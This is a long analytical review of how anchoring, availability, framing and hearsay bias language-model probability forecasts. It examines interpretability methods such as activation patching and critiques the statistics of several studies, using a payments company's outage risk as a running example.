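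The link between confidence and resistance was weak in the pooled results for the two base models and clearly stronger in the instruction-tuned and distilled models. Owusu and Feldman suggest that the base models may express confidence on different scales, which would hide a link within each model. They support this with a separate regression for each model, but these are hard to interpret. Each regression includes a term for every question, and a model has only one baseline confidence per question. Confidence therefore can't explain any variation that those terms don't already explain, a problem the pooled results don't have.

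High anchors moved more probability than low ones. In the base models, the average estimate moved towards the anchor on at least 92% of questions, whether the anchor was high or low. In the instruction-tuned models, it did so on 78% and 86% of questions after high anchors but only 64% and 50% after low ones. Chance alone would produce 50%, and Owusu and Feldman accept that the low anchors may have made those models' answers less stable without pulling them in either direction. The comparison does not appear to control for how far each anchor was from the model's own estimate. For Gandhi, the low anchor was 14 years below the true age and the high anchor was one year above it.

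If high anchors do shift estimates more than low ones, stray numbers would tend to raise estimates of rare risks, because when the true chance of an event is 1%, nearly every other percentage in a prompt is higher. Averaging over many prompts would not remove the error.

A model's confidence in this sense is separate from the probability it forecasts. A model can be very sure that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. A model whose answers to the same question range from 2% to 15% has a spread-out distribution and may be easy to anchor, even though it always considers an outage unlikely. The company could therefore ask the question several times and treat widely varying answers as a warning. This is a reasonable precaution, but the evidence for it comes from small models choosing among fixed answers.

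### Which part of the prompt changes the probabilities?

Researchers have also looked for the causes of anchoring in the models' own calculations. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), by Felipe Valencia-Clavijo, takes the simplest approach, measuring how anchors change the probabilities of candidate answers in six open models. It adds alternative questions and anchor pairs to reduce the chance that a model is repeating a published experiment. Most effects were in the expected direction, but their size varied widely between models.

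A change in probability could come from the anchor or from some other part of the prompt. Valencia-Clavijo separates them with Banzhaf values, a method from game theory for dividing up responsibility among players. Here the players are sections of the prompt. To find the contribution of one section, the researcher adds it to every possible combination of the others and averages the change in the answer's log probability:

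contribution of section i = average over all combinations S of [v(S with i) − v(S without i)],

where v is the log probability of the answer when the prompt contains only those sections.

Suppose a prompt has an anchor, a background paragraph and a formatting instruction. The paragraph and the instruction can each be present or absent, which gives four cases. If adding the anchor changes the log probability by 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 in those cases, its average contribution is 0.4. A single comparison might have given 0.2 or 0.6, depending on what else was in the prompt.

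Valencia-Clavijo then combined these contributions with the changes in behaviour into one sensitivity score. Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B, all small models from 2023 or early 2024, had the highest scores. Some other models changed their answers substantially without a matching contribution from the anchor, so those changes were not good evidence of anchoring. The method identifies which words in the prompt matter, but researchers have to intervene inside the network to find out what it does with them.

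### Activation patching and the early layers

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it holds a set of internal values, called activations, for every token in the prompt. Attention modules bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward modules transform the values at each token separately. Huang and colleagues used activation patching to find where in this process the anchor has an effect. The method requires three kinds of run:

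1. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researchers disturb the input so that the model's prediction changes.
3. In the restoration run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer. If this brings the original prediction back, that activation carries information the prediction depends on.

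The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and ten questions on which the model had already shown anchoring. Restoring the attention activations at "higher", "lower" and the anchor in the comparison questions had a clear effect, but no more than restoring them at the question's ordinary subject words. Restoring them at the model's own earlier reply of "Higher" or "Lower" had little effect, which counts against explaining the anchoring as consistency with its first answer. The anchor tokens had an effect only before the middle layers.

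Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow and occurs mainly at an early stage, when the model combines tokens into meaningful units. But their result could also reflect how attention generally works, by copying information from one token to later ones. Once the later tokens have the information about the anchor, restoring the anchor token makes no difference, even if the later layers are still using that information. A useful fact in the prompt could produce the same pattern. The experiment shows roughly when information leaves the anchor token, but it doesn't rule out that the later layers contribute to the bias.

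The researchers also used another language model to find mentions of the anchor in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. Mentions were more common on questions where the answer was anchored. The researchers suggest that other information in a chain of reasoning gradually dilutes the anchor's early effect. The model may also sometimes discuss the anchor because it treats the number as a clue. Removing the mentions from the reasoning and letting the model continue would help distinguish these explanations.

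### Attribution patching and the connections between components

Activation patching is slow because each location needs its own run. A prompt of 60 tokens in a 32-layer model with two modules per layer has 3,840 locations. Attribution patching replaces most of these runs with an estimate. The researchers run the model on two versions of a prompt, such as one with the anchor and one without, and record how each activation differs. They also calculate a gradient, which is how much the final result would change if the activation changed slightly. Then

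estimated effect = difference in activation × gradient.

A few runs are enough to rank every component. The estimate assumes that effects grow in proportion to the size of the change. It can be wrong for large changes, so researchers need to check the most important components directly.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, applied this method to base and instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions in which one option is correct and another matches the anchor. They measured the difference between the two options' logits, the scores a model computes before converting them into probabilities. If the correct option scores 4.0 and the anchor option 2.5, the difference is 1.5 and the model favours the correct option by about 4.5 to 1. If an anchor reduces the difference to 0.5,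 the odds fall to about 1.6 to 1. The researchers confirmed that this measure tracks anchoring in the models' answers.

The part of the network that carries the anchor's influence can be described as a set of nodes or a set of edges. A node is a component, such as an attention module, and an edge is a connection through which one component's output affects another. When the two descriptions were compared, selecting edges reproduced the anchoring signal more faithfully than selecting nodes. This is probably because the same components also have other functions, and only some of their connections carry the anchor's influence. If so, switching off whole components to remove anchoring could damage unrelated abilities.

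Owusu and colleagues locate the effect more precisely than the ten-question experiment does, but only for small models and for questions with a correct option. A forecast has no option that the researchers can mark as correct beforehand, so they would have to compare the anchor with the model's unanchored estimate.

### Three explanations

The experiments are relevant to three possible explanations for anchoring. Models may reproduce anchored estimates from their training text. They may treat a number as evidence and give it more weight when they are uncertain. Or attention may carry any number in the prompt into the answer, even one that refers to something unrelated. Owusu and Feldman compare the second explanation to theories that human anchoring is a reasonable compromise between accuracy and the effort of further thought.

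These explanations can be compared by what each would predict on its own.

| Test | Learned human pattern | Weighting by uncertainty | Attention to any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random number with a comparison question | A pull of human size | No pull, if the model accepts that the number is random | A pull of any size, up to copying |
| Unrelated number with no comparison | Almost no pull | No pull | A pull |
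| Same number from a reliable source | A stronger pull than from a random one | A much stronger pull, especially when the model is unsure | The same pull as from a random one |

Attention to any number in the prompt, relevant or not, best explains the results for small models. Qwen3-8B nearly copied numbers that the prompt had called random, with an anchoring index well above the 0.4 to 0.6 that Huang and colleagues give as typical of people. A slot-machine number changed Llama-3.2-1B's answers to most questions, whereas people barely respond to incidental anchors. Neither result looks like an accurate imitation of people or a sensible use of cues. The base models' estimates in Owusu and Feldman's study also moved towards irrelevant numbers, so the effect can arise in pretraining, before any training on human ratings.

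The model's uncertainty still seems to affect how much its answer changes. But uncertainty alone cannot explain why a number from a slot machine has any influence, since a random number should get zero weight however little the model knows. The two explanations fit together if attention to the number shifts the model's probabilities and the model's confidence determines how much they can shift.

The evidence on larger models is less decisive. The reasoning models in the SynAnchors study responded to comparison questions much more than to slot machines, as people do. They could have learned this pattern from people, or they could be treating the comparison as a hint and have learned to disregard slot machines. The recent models in Jhang's experiment showed little anchoring, but all three explanations predict little anchoring when a model already knows the answer.

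### Experiments that would separate them

A useful first step would be to measure how far an anchor shifts the log odds of a model's answers on questions where its confidence varies. A constant shift would support the explanation that the model simply attends to numbers. Confident models would then resist anchors more because the same shift in log odds changes a probability less when it is near 0 or 1. If the shift shrank as confidence grew, the model would be adjusting how much weight it gives the anchor. Owusu and Feldman's data could already partly answer this question, because they include the probabilities of all nine answers before and after each anchor.

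The slot-machine tests also need a better control. A prompt that says a slot machine stopped but gives no number would show how much of the change in the estimate comes from adding an odd sentence. Researchers could then vary the number's form by writing "seventy-nine" instead of "79", or by attaching it to kilograms when the question asks for a percentage. If the change depends on matching digits, that would suggest copying. The model may be doing something more like considering the number as an answer if the change depends on whether that answer would be plausible.

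Researchers could test whether the pattern comes from human writing by training two small models on texts that differ only in whether people's estimates shift toward numbers they have just seen. If imitation is the cause, only the model trained on anchored estimates should show the effect. Doing this with large models would be expensive.

Researchers could use patching to locate the connections that carry a random number into the answer, and then check whether the same connections carry a reliable source's figure. This is the most important question for correcting the bias, because if the connections are separate, it may be possible to block only the ones that carry the random number. If they are shared, blocking them would also stop the payments company's model from using a rival's outage record, so lowering its anchoring index to zero this way would make its forecasts worse.

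## Do models overrate vivid, recent or heavily reported events?

An event can be prominent in a model's training text or in its prompt. The training text may contain thousands of articles about payment outages and almost none about the months when every payment went through. The prompt may contain an account of a dramatic outage that a user pasted in, or ten articles about it that a news search returned. The payments company can change only the prompt. Most researchers are similarly limited, since they can add a paragraph to a prompt and see what changes but can't retrain a large model with part of the news removed.

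### The dispute about dramatic deaths

Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded in 1978 that people overestimate dramatic causes of death and underestimate undramatic ones. They did not test this difference statistically, and Pachur notes that later writers relied almost entirely on this one study.

Pachur screened 816 articles and found two more datasets with both people's estimates and a measure of media coverage, one from Germany and one from Switzerland. The three datasets had 74, 45 and 85 participants. Pachur classed 22 causes as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, using the original researchers' own remarks, and then converted deaths, coverage and estimates into relative ranks:

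relative rank = (rank − 1) ÷ (number of causes − 1).

Causes of death are ranked from 0 for the rarest to 1 for the most common. A cause's rank by media coverage minus its rank by actual deaths shows how far the media distort its position. Using its rank by people's estimates instead of coverage shows how far people misjudge it.

In media coverage, the distortion was 0.256 higher for dramatic causes than for undramatic ones, or about ten places in a list of 41. In people's estimates, the difference was 0.032, just over one place, and the margin of error included zero. The 1978 data showed the effect when analysed alone, but the German and Swiss data favoured no effect. Together, the three datasets favoured no difference by about 7 to 1.

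Pachur also found that the number of cases people could recall among family, friends and acquaintances predicted their estimates in all three datasets, while media coverage predicted them only in the 1978 data. Pachur concludes that people may discount what they remember from the news and rely on cases among people they know. This would be sensible, because deaths in people's own circles followed the true ranking somewhat more closely than news coverage did.

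There are two reasons to be cautious about Pachur's result. First, the analysis uses ranks, so the size of an error counts only if it changes the order. The huge overestimate for botulism in 1978, for example, counts only if it moves botulism past other causes. For a company deciding how much to spend on a risk, the size of the error matters most. Second, the overall result became inconclusive when Pachur added eight datasets that had estimates but no coverage figures.

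Both analyses find that the news is skewed, but they differ on whether people's judgements are. If Pachur is right, people correct for the news with what they know from their acquaintances. A language model has no acquaintances, so it might show a stronger availability bias than people do, inherited from the coverage itself rather than from human misjudgement. However, its training text probably includes mortality tables and textbooks, which survey respondents did not have in front of them.

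A model that estimated deaths in proportion to the newspaper reports Lichtenstein's team counted would overstate homicide relative to suicide by a factor of about 12, while one that recalled the official table would make no error. We cannot tell from data on people which of these a model does.

### Testing models against official statistics

A good test would compare a model's estimates with official statistics for each hazard. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) come fairly close in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*. They gave 20 models a long series of psychological tests, including an availability task based on Lichtenstein's work on causes of death. GPT-4o, GPT-4, DeepSeek v2.5 and the two larger Qwen models were much less susceptible than people to most of the decision-making biases.

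This is weak evidence that those models judge hazards well. The availability result is a single accuracy score per model, so it does not show which hazards a model overrated or by how much. The models date from 2024 or earlier. They may also have seen the 1978 study in training, because it is famous. Zhou and colleagues checked for this problem by changing names and numbers in three of their tests, and most scores barely changed, but they did not check the availability task this way.

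A more decisive test would start with a few hundred hazards that have reliable official counts, such as causes of death, floods, factory fires and data breaches. For each one, the researchers would count the reports in a news archive, or in the training data itself if the developer has published it. They would then ask the model for its estimate, with web search off, and fit

log(estimate) = a + b × log(true number) + c × log(number of reports).

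The coefficient c measures the effect of coverage. If c is zero, coverage makes no difference once the true number is taken into account. If c is 0.3, a hazard with ten times the coverage of an equally common one gets an estimate about twice as high, because 10^0.3 is about 2. The analysis includes b because a model may share people's tendency to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. That tendency would put b below 1, and without b the analysis could mistake it for availability.

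The test should also include figures the model is unlikely to have memorized, such as deaths from falls in one region, or cannot have memorized, such as totals for a year after its training ended. If c is near zero for famous national totals but well above zero for these figures, memorized answers are masking a bias that would appear in the model's forecasts.

### The lean towards "yes"

Forecasting records offer indirect evidence about the training text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) used 568 questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025 on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. Three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, estimated the probability of "yes" for each question. On average, Claude's forecasts were too high by 7 percentage points, GPT-4o's by 12 and Gemini's by 14.

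Availability could explain why a model might expect events more often than they occur. Journalists write much more about a merger that may happen or a war that may break out than about the same companies staying separate or the same countries staying at peace, and models are trained on that text.

Hedging toward 50% could also explain the overestimates. If 35% of the questions resolve "yes", a program that always answers 50% will be too high by 15 points on average, regardless of news coverage. Spiro also found that events the models put at about 50% usually happened less than half the time, which fits either explanation. Spiro did not measure coverage, but a researcher could separate the two explanations by comparing heavily reported events with obscure ones that happen equally often. A larger error for the heavily reported events would point to availability, since hedging would produce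 the same error for both.

Some of the models had probably been exposed to the answers. Spiro flagged 154 questions that all three models answered correctly and with extreme confidence. Such exposure would tend to make the models' lean toward overestimation look smaller than it is, because a model that has been exposed to an outcome is less likely to overestimate its probability.

The three models also tended to be wrong on the same questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that they amount to a single forecaster with some noise. Shared training text could produce shared errors, but this figure greatly exaggerates the evidence for them. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 or 0, so any two forecasters' errors contain the same outcome. Suppose 40% of questions resolve "yes" and two programs guess independently,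 with answers scattered around 50% by a standard deviation of 15 points. The correlation between their errors is

variance of outcomes ÷ (variance of outcomes + variance of forecasts) = 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.0225) = 0.91.

These programs share no information and no bias, yet their errors correlate more strongly than those of the real models. It would be fairer to correlate the forecasts separately for questions that resolved "yes" and for those that resolved "no". The result matters to anyone who hopes to cancel out errors by averaging several models.

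Spiro infers that the models learned existing human biases from their training data. The most direct evidence is a comparison with the Metaculus community. Spiro calculated the community's average error in each of five subject areas, using questions that resolved before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The correlation with the models' errors was 0.87.

Five points are too few to support this. The correlation narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it depends heavily on technology, where both the models and the community were too high by 25 points. The community's figure comes from 16 questions. Without technology, the correlation falls to about 0.55. The models and the community were also scored on the same outcomes, so if unusually few of those technology questions happened to resolve "yes", both would look too optimistic about technology, regardless of what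 either had read. For questions that resolved after ChatGPT's launch, the correlation was −0.28, but chance could easily explain the change between the two periods.

### Is one recent example evidence?

Experiments on the prompt can be cleaner, because the researcher decides what the model sees. Malberg and colleagues also tested their 20 models, all from 2024 or earlier, for availability. The model reads about a business event and estimates the probability of a particular outcome. In a separate conversation, it answers the same question after reading a recent example of that outcome. The score is

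(estimate with example − estimate without it) ÷ the larger of the two.

GPT-4o scored 0.13. Averaged over the 20 models, availability ranked 17th of the 30 biases in the study, with a score no higher than 0.24, compared with 0.39 for anchoring and 0.41 for framing. By this measure, then, a recent example had a weaker effect than an anchor or a change of wording. (Knipper and colleagues tested availability too, but their headline figure, biased answers in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases, combines all eight of their biases.)

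The score is hard to convert into a change in risk because a ten-point rise gives 0.14 when it is from 60% to 70% but 0.50 when it is from 10% to 20%. An average of 0.13 could mean that the model raises its estimate slightly in most scenarios, or that it doubles a low estimate in a quarter of them and is unaffected by the example in the rest.

It is also unclear that the model should ignore the example. If an estimate p rests on the equivalent of n past observations, one new case of the outcome should change it to

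(n × p + 1) ÷ (n + 1).

The payments company had 3 outages in 60 months, so p is 5% and n is 60. One more month with an outage raises the estimate to 4 in 61, or 6.6%. A new company might also start from 5%, but as a guess given the weight of only five months of data, so one outage should raise its estimate to 21%. That answer would be about three times too high for the payments company. Malberg's prompts don't specify how much evidence supports the first estimate, so it isn't possible to tell which case applies. The answer options are also ten points apart, which is too far to show the correct change from 5% to 6.6%.

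The formula assumes that the example is a new observation and that nobody picked it for its outcome. If the company pastes in an account of an outage already counted among the three, the estimate should not change. If a manager finds an outage by searching the industry for one, that shows only that outages happen somewhere.

A better experiment would state the full record, such as 3 outages in 60 months, and then describe one of the outages. One version would describe it in a dry sentence, and another in a page about stranded customers and a furious chief executive. Since both versions would include the same record, any difference between the forecasts would come from the description. A third version, with an equally long page about an uneventful month, would show whether the drama or the amount of text matters.

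### More reports with the same balance

Prominence can also come from the number of reports. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, gave nine models 36 statements about two companies. The larger company had 16 positive and 8 negative reports, and the smaller one had 8 positive and 4 negative, so both had twice as many positive reports as negative ones. The models then had to choose one company to invest in. In a similar task, they read about the good and bad behaviour of two communities of animals and had to choose a teammate from one of them.

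The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, and each answered 100 times. Most favoured the company or community with more reports, but two small open models, from the Llama and Gemma families, did not in the investment task. One hundred people did each task, and their preference was weaker. More than 40% chose the company or community with fewer reports, and the results did not differ significantly from an even split at the 1% level.

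Mai and colleagues treat any preference between the companies as an illusion because the balance of reports is the same for both, but a larger sample is better evidence. Someone who starts with no opinion about either company and updates on the reports should put the probability that the next report is positive at 17/26, or 65.4%, for the larger company and 9/14, or 64.3%, for the smaller. A cautious investor has a further reason to prefer the company with the longer record. If the answer has to be one company or the other, a difference of one percentage point is enough to justify choosing the larger company every time.

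The choices therefore show that the number of reports affects the models more than it affects people, but not that the models misjudge the companies. Asking for probabilities would be more informative. Estimates of 65% and 64% would fit the evidence, while 80% and 60% would mean that the model had treated the number of reports as good news.

### Adding news to a forecasting prompt

Heavily reported events are most likely to reach the prompt through a news search. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested how such a search affects forecasts. They took 150 questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, all from January to July 2025 and about events after the models' training ended. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered each question twice, once with only the question and its date, and once with up to ten news snippets published before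 the question was created.

Average accuracy across the six subject areas and four models fell only slightly, from 64% to 62%, but the averages for each area differed much more.

| Subject | Correct without news | Correct with news | Largest change in one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% | +28 points (GPT-4.1) |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | +16 points (DeepSeek-R1) |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | +8 points (GPT-5) |
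| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | −12 points (GPT-4.1) |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | −16 points (Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-R1) |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | −28 points (DeepSeek-R1) |

Each area has only 25 questions, so a single question is worth four points and one model's accuracy has a standard error of about ten points. Because the four models answered the same questions, a few misleading articles could lower several scores at once. The results for finance and entertainment are large enough to be interesting, but a new set of questions might well reverse some of the smaller differences. GPT-5, the newest of the four, did not lose accuracy in any area, so the other three models' losses in technology and entertainment may not apply to current models.

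The Brier scores in the study are less trustworthy than the accuracy figures. GPT-4.1 answered 22 of 25 geopolitics questions correctly without news, but its Brier score was 0.40. If its probabilities were on the same side of 50% as its answers, each correct answer would score at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the average could not exceed 0.34. The calculation may have treated some of the model's confidence in "no" as a probability of "yes".

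Karkar and Chopra attribute the harm partly to recency bias, meaning that models give too much weight to the latest headlines. Their example is a question from 11 June 2025 on whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 two days later, which it was not. The model put the chance at 34% without news, and at 54% when given news that the index had just returned to 6,000 and that strategists had raised their targets.

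Part of that rise was justified. In its first answer, the model wrote that it lacked the current level of the index, and it considered several possibilities. It estimated a low chance if the index was well below 6,000 and a 50% to 65% chance if the index was already at 6,000 or more. The news included the current level, and 54% was consistent with the model's earlier reasoning.

The answer was probably still too high. The index had to rise from 6,000 to 6,050, or about 0.8%, in two days. If daily movements have a standard deviation of 1%, the chance of such a rise is about 28%. Some of the excess may have come from the headlines. One snippet reported a year-end target of 6,050, the same number as in the question, but a year-end target is little evidence of where the index will be in two days. The effect could be anchoring as easily as availability, and this is only one forecast.

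The other main example is a question created on 11 April 2025 about whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. According to the main text of the study, the model switched from a correct "no" to a wrong "yes" after reading headlines from late April and May about a rumoured increase. But in the appendix's full record, the probability of "yes" rises from 12% to 42%, and the answer stays "no" and counts as correct. The headlines also should not have been in the prompt, because they were published after the question was created.

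The appendix also gives a good reason for the rise. Without news, the model treated a tariff above 150% as a huge and unlikely step. The news reported that some tariffs had already reached 145%, which should raise a forecaster's probability considerably. Forecasters could disagree about whether 42% was too high, but the example does not show that rumours misled the model.

A third example fits availability better, because the most widely reported meaning of an abbreviation displaced the right one. The question was whether "MATS applications", meaning applications to an academic programme, would open in March. Without news, the model interpreted the question correctly and gave a probability of 58%. Applications did open that month. The news search, however, mostly returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials. With those articles, the model interpreted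 the question as being about the trucking show and lowered its forecast to 35%. A forecasting system could prevent this kind of error by checking that each article concerns the subject of the question before adding it to the prompt.

A cleaner test of news coverage would keep the facts the same and change only how often they appear. A researcher could give a model one article about an outage at a rival company, and then ten differently worded articles about the same outage. The extra articles aren't evidence of more outages, so the forecast should stay almost the same. The payments company could run this test before connecting its model to a news search.

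## Does wording change the probability a model gives, or the advice it draws from it?

The payments company might ask its model how likely an outage is, or it might supply the probability itself and ask whether to buy a backup system. Wording can distort either answer. It changed the estimate when the model put an outage at 5% but uninterrupted service at only 88%. If the company supplies the 5% and the model recommends the backup system under one description of that risk but not another, the wording has changed only the advice, and checking the model's numbers would not reveal the problem.

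### Advice when the probability is fixed

To isolate the effect of wording on advice, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, built 240 scenarios about important decisions, with 60 each in healthcare, finance, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights. In one, a person is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain wording gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and the loss wording gives a 40% chance that there will not be one. Each scenario appeared with a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of success. The model had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rate the risk from 1 to 5.

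Across seven models, the two wordings produced different recommendations in 32.4% of cases. Recommendations switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6% of cases. In 92% of the changes, the loss wording moved the advice one step towards "no", either from "yes" to "uncertain" or from "uncertain" to "no". GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, was the least consistent, changing its recommendation in 63% of cases. The other six ranged from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 33% for GPT-5, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 23%. Zhang and colleagues do not report results by domain, so it is unclear whether medical advice is more sensitive to wording than financial advice.

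Random variation explains little of this. When the researchers ran three of the models several times on conversational versions of the prompts, answers disagreed 7% of the time when the wording was the same and 34% of the time when it differed.

The loss wording raised the risk rating by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20%, but by only 0.11 when it was 80%. A 5% chance of an outage is a 95% chance of success, which is higher than any the study tested. If the trend continues, wording affects advice about rare failures less than the averages suggest.

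Most of the scenarios have no correct recommendation, because they leave out how much the person would mind losing the money. The model could also be using the wording as evidence about the person. Someone who mentions the chance of failure may be more worried about it, and a human adviser might reasonably respond with more caution. However, the company's staff may have copied the wording from a supplier's brochure, and then it isn't evidence of how much risk the company can bear.

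Zhang and colleagues also tried two remedies. Stating both probabilities in the prompt ("60% that it will, 40% that it will not") reduced the disagreement to 7%, about the same as between repeated answers to one wording. This could have worked by correcting a misreading of the risk or by removing hints about the user's mood, and the result doesn't show which. Telling the model to identify both probabilities itself and ignore the phrasing reduced the disagreement only to 23%, which suggests that the problem is not just a failure to subtract from 100.

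### Choosing between a sure thing and a gamble

Framing effects can be even larger when the model has to choose between two options. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested the models on the disease problem and three variants about a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, each offering a choice between a safe option and a gamble. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, answered without reasoning first. All six chose the safe option less often when the outcomes were worded as losses rather than gains. The drop ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick.

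The models could then read up to four cards with further details about the options. With four cards, the gap fell from 62 points to 4 in GPT-4.1 but rose from 60 to 66 in GPT-4o-mini. The drop in GPT-4.1 may not mean that the model became less sensitive to wording. Most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble, and GPT-4.1 already chose the safe option every time under the gain wording, so anything that made the gamble less attractive would have narrowed the gap.

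Reasoning models may do better on this task. Chandramouli and Gernand describe a study of 20 models by Ge and colleagues (2026), in which conversational models were sensitive to the wording and reasoning models were not. Yet GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, changed its advice in a third of Zhang's cases. The results may differ because a reasoning model can work out that 200 people saved out of 600 means 400 deaths, and so recognise the two versions as the same problem, while no such calculation settles whether to invest in a friend's startup.

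Moral advice can depend on wording too. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) found that four small open models agreed in 24% of answers that people should take a given action, but rejected in 77% of answers the statement that people should not take it.

### Success rates and failure rates

In the same study as the random-number anchors, Jhang tested whether wording changes the estimate itself, using problems whose answer can be calculated. In a typical problem, 60% of cases belong to one group and 40% to another. One version gives each group's success rate and the other gives each group's failure rate, but both ask for the overall chance of success.

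Suppose the success rates are 50% and 40%. The overall chance of success is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 40% = 46%. The failure version lists failure rates of 50% and 60%. If the model averages these with the same weights but doesn't convert the result to a chance of success, it answers 54%, and its answers to the two versions differ by 8 percentage points.

Answers from four models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 and Spark X2.6) differed by an average of 9.2 points between the two versions. The difference fell to zero when the prompt asked the models to write out the arithmetic first. An earlier round used only three pairs of problems and unusual answer scales, such as 0 to 13. In that round, the average difference was 22 points for Nemotron 3.5 with reasoning off and zero for gpt-oss-120b, which reasoned before it answered.

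These gaps seem to occur because the model skips arithmetic, not because it assesses the risk differently. If so, they matter when a model combines failure rates from a maintenance log, and they are simple to fix. We can infer less from them about forecasts of a war or a merger, where the prompt contains no figures that determine the answer.

### A fact or a rumour

Wording can also affect how much a model changes its estimate in response to new evidence. Such evidence might be news of a nearby water festival, which makes rain a less likely explanation for wet pavements. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models short situations, each with a statement about it and new information that made the statement more or less likely. One version introduced the information with "Here is something else you learned", and the other with "Someone said that". The table shows how far the estimates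 moved in the expected direction, averaged over 120 situations.

| Model | Movement when "learned" (points) | Reduction when "someone said" (points) | Reduction as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 26.6 | 4.1 | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 4.1 | 14% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.9 | 8.9 | 31% |
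| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 | 5% |

Of the 15 model configurations in the study, 13 moved reliably less after hearsay. The exceptions were gpt-oss-120b and a small Qwen model.

Stating a fact and reporting that someone said it are not equivalent, so this is not strictly a framing effect. An anonymous speaker can be mistaken, so hearsay should count for less. Suppose a fact would raise an estimate from 50% to 75%, and the speaker knows the fact 80% of the time and otherwise says something uninformative. The estimate should then rise to 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50% = 70%, so the increase is a fifth smaller. GPT-6.1 Sol's reduction is about that size. By this standard, the model that barely distinguishes a rumour from a fact may be making the larger mistake. But nobody knows how reliable "someone" is, and Jhang makes no claim about how far the estimates should have moved.

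Two details are harder to justify as sensible discounting. Discounting should only make estimates move less, but hearsay also made more of them move in the wrong direction (11.7% instead of 9.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol). Random variation could explain some of these reversals, since a smaller movement is easier to reverse. The discount was also larger for hearsay that made a statement less likely. In GPT-6.1 Sol, such hearsay lowered the estimate by 16.5 points instead of 24.7, while hearsay that made a statement more likely raised the estimate by 23.3 points instead of 25.9. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on low effort showed a similar imbalance. Jhang noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test. If it is confirmed, a forecaster that reads conflicting rumours would tend to give too much weight to those that suggest the event will happen.

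### Checks that need no outcome

In Jhang's arithmetic problems, the correct answer exposes the error. A forecaster has no correct answer yet, but its probabilities still have to fit together. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) sets out tests based on this idea. If P(A) is the probability that A happens, four of them are:

- **Negation:** P(A) + P(not A) = 1.
- **Paraphrase:** two questions with the same meaning get the same probability.
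- **Consequence:** if A implies B, P(A) is no higher than P(B). An outage of more than four hours cannot be likelier than an outage of any length.
- **And/or:** P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B).

Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that a ceasefire will hold and, in a separate conversation, a 60% chance that it will not. The second answer implies a 40% chance that it will hold, so the model has given two different probabilities for the same event. If an aid agency sends its staff back once the chance of the ceasefire holding reaches 35%, its decision depends on which question it asked.

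The gap also means that the errors in the two answers add up to at least 10 points. They add up to exactly 10 if the true chance that the ceasefire holds is between 30% and 40%, and to more if it is outside that range. A bettor could profit from the gap without knowing anything about the war. If tickets were priced at the model's probabilities, one paying $1 if the ceasefire holds would cost 30 cents, and one paying $1 if it fails would cost 60 cents. The bettor could buy both for 90 cents and collect $1 either way.

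The consequence check implies that "A and B" cannot be more likely than A alone or B alone. People often break this rule, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In a 1983 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda in a way that fits the stereotype of a feminist. Participants rated it more likely that she was a feminist and a bank teller than that she was a bank teller.

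### How coherent are recent models?

In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), the early chatbot model GPT-3.5 made the same mistake on a similar problem, choosing the combined description in 18 of 20 trials. Ten of 20 people chose it.

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) found GPT-5's probabilities much more coherent than those of 553 people who had estimated candidates' chances of winning various states in the 2020 US presidential election. GPT-5 answered the same 78 questions once for each person, playing someone of the same age, gender, education and home state. It broke the conjunction rule in 18.8% of its judgements, and people did so in 58.5% of theirs. People often rated "A and B" as more likely than A and more likely than B, but GPT-5 almost never did. Its probabilities for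 Trump and Biden winning the same state added up to almost exactly 100%, while people's totals missed 100% by an average of 25 points.

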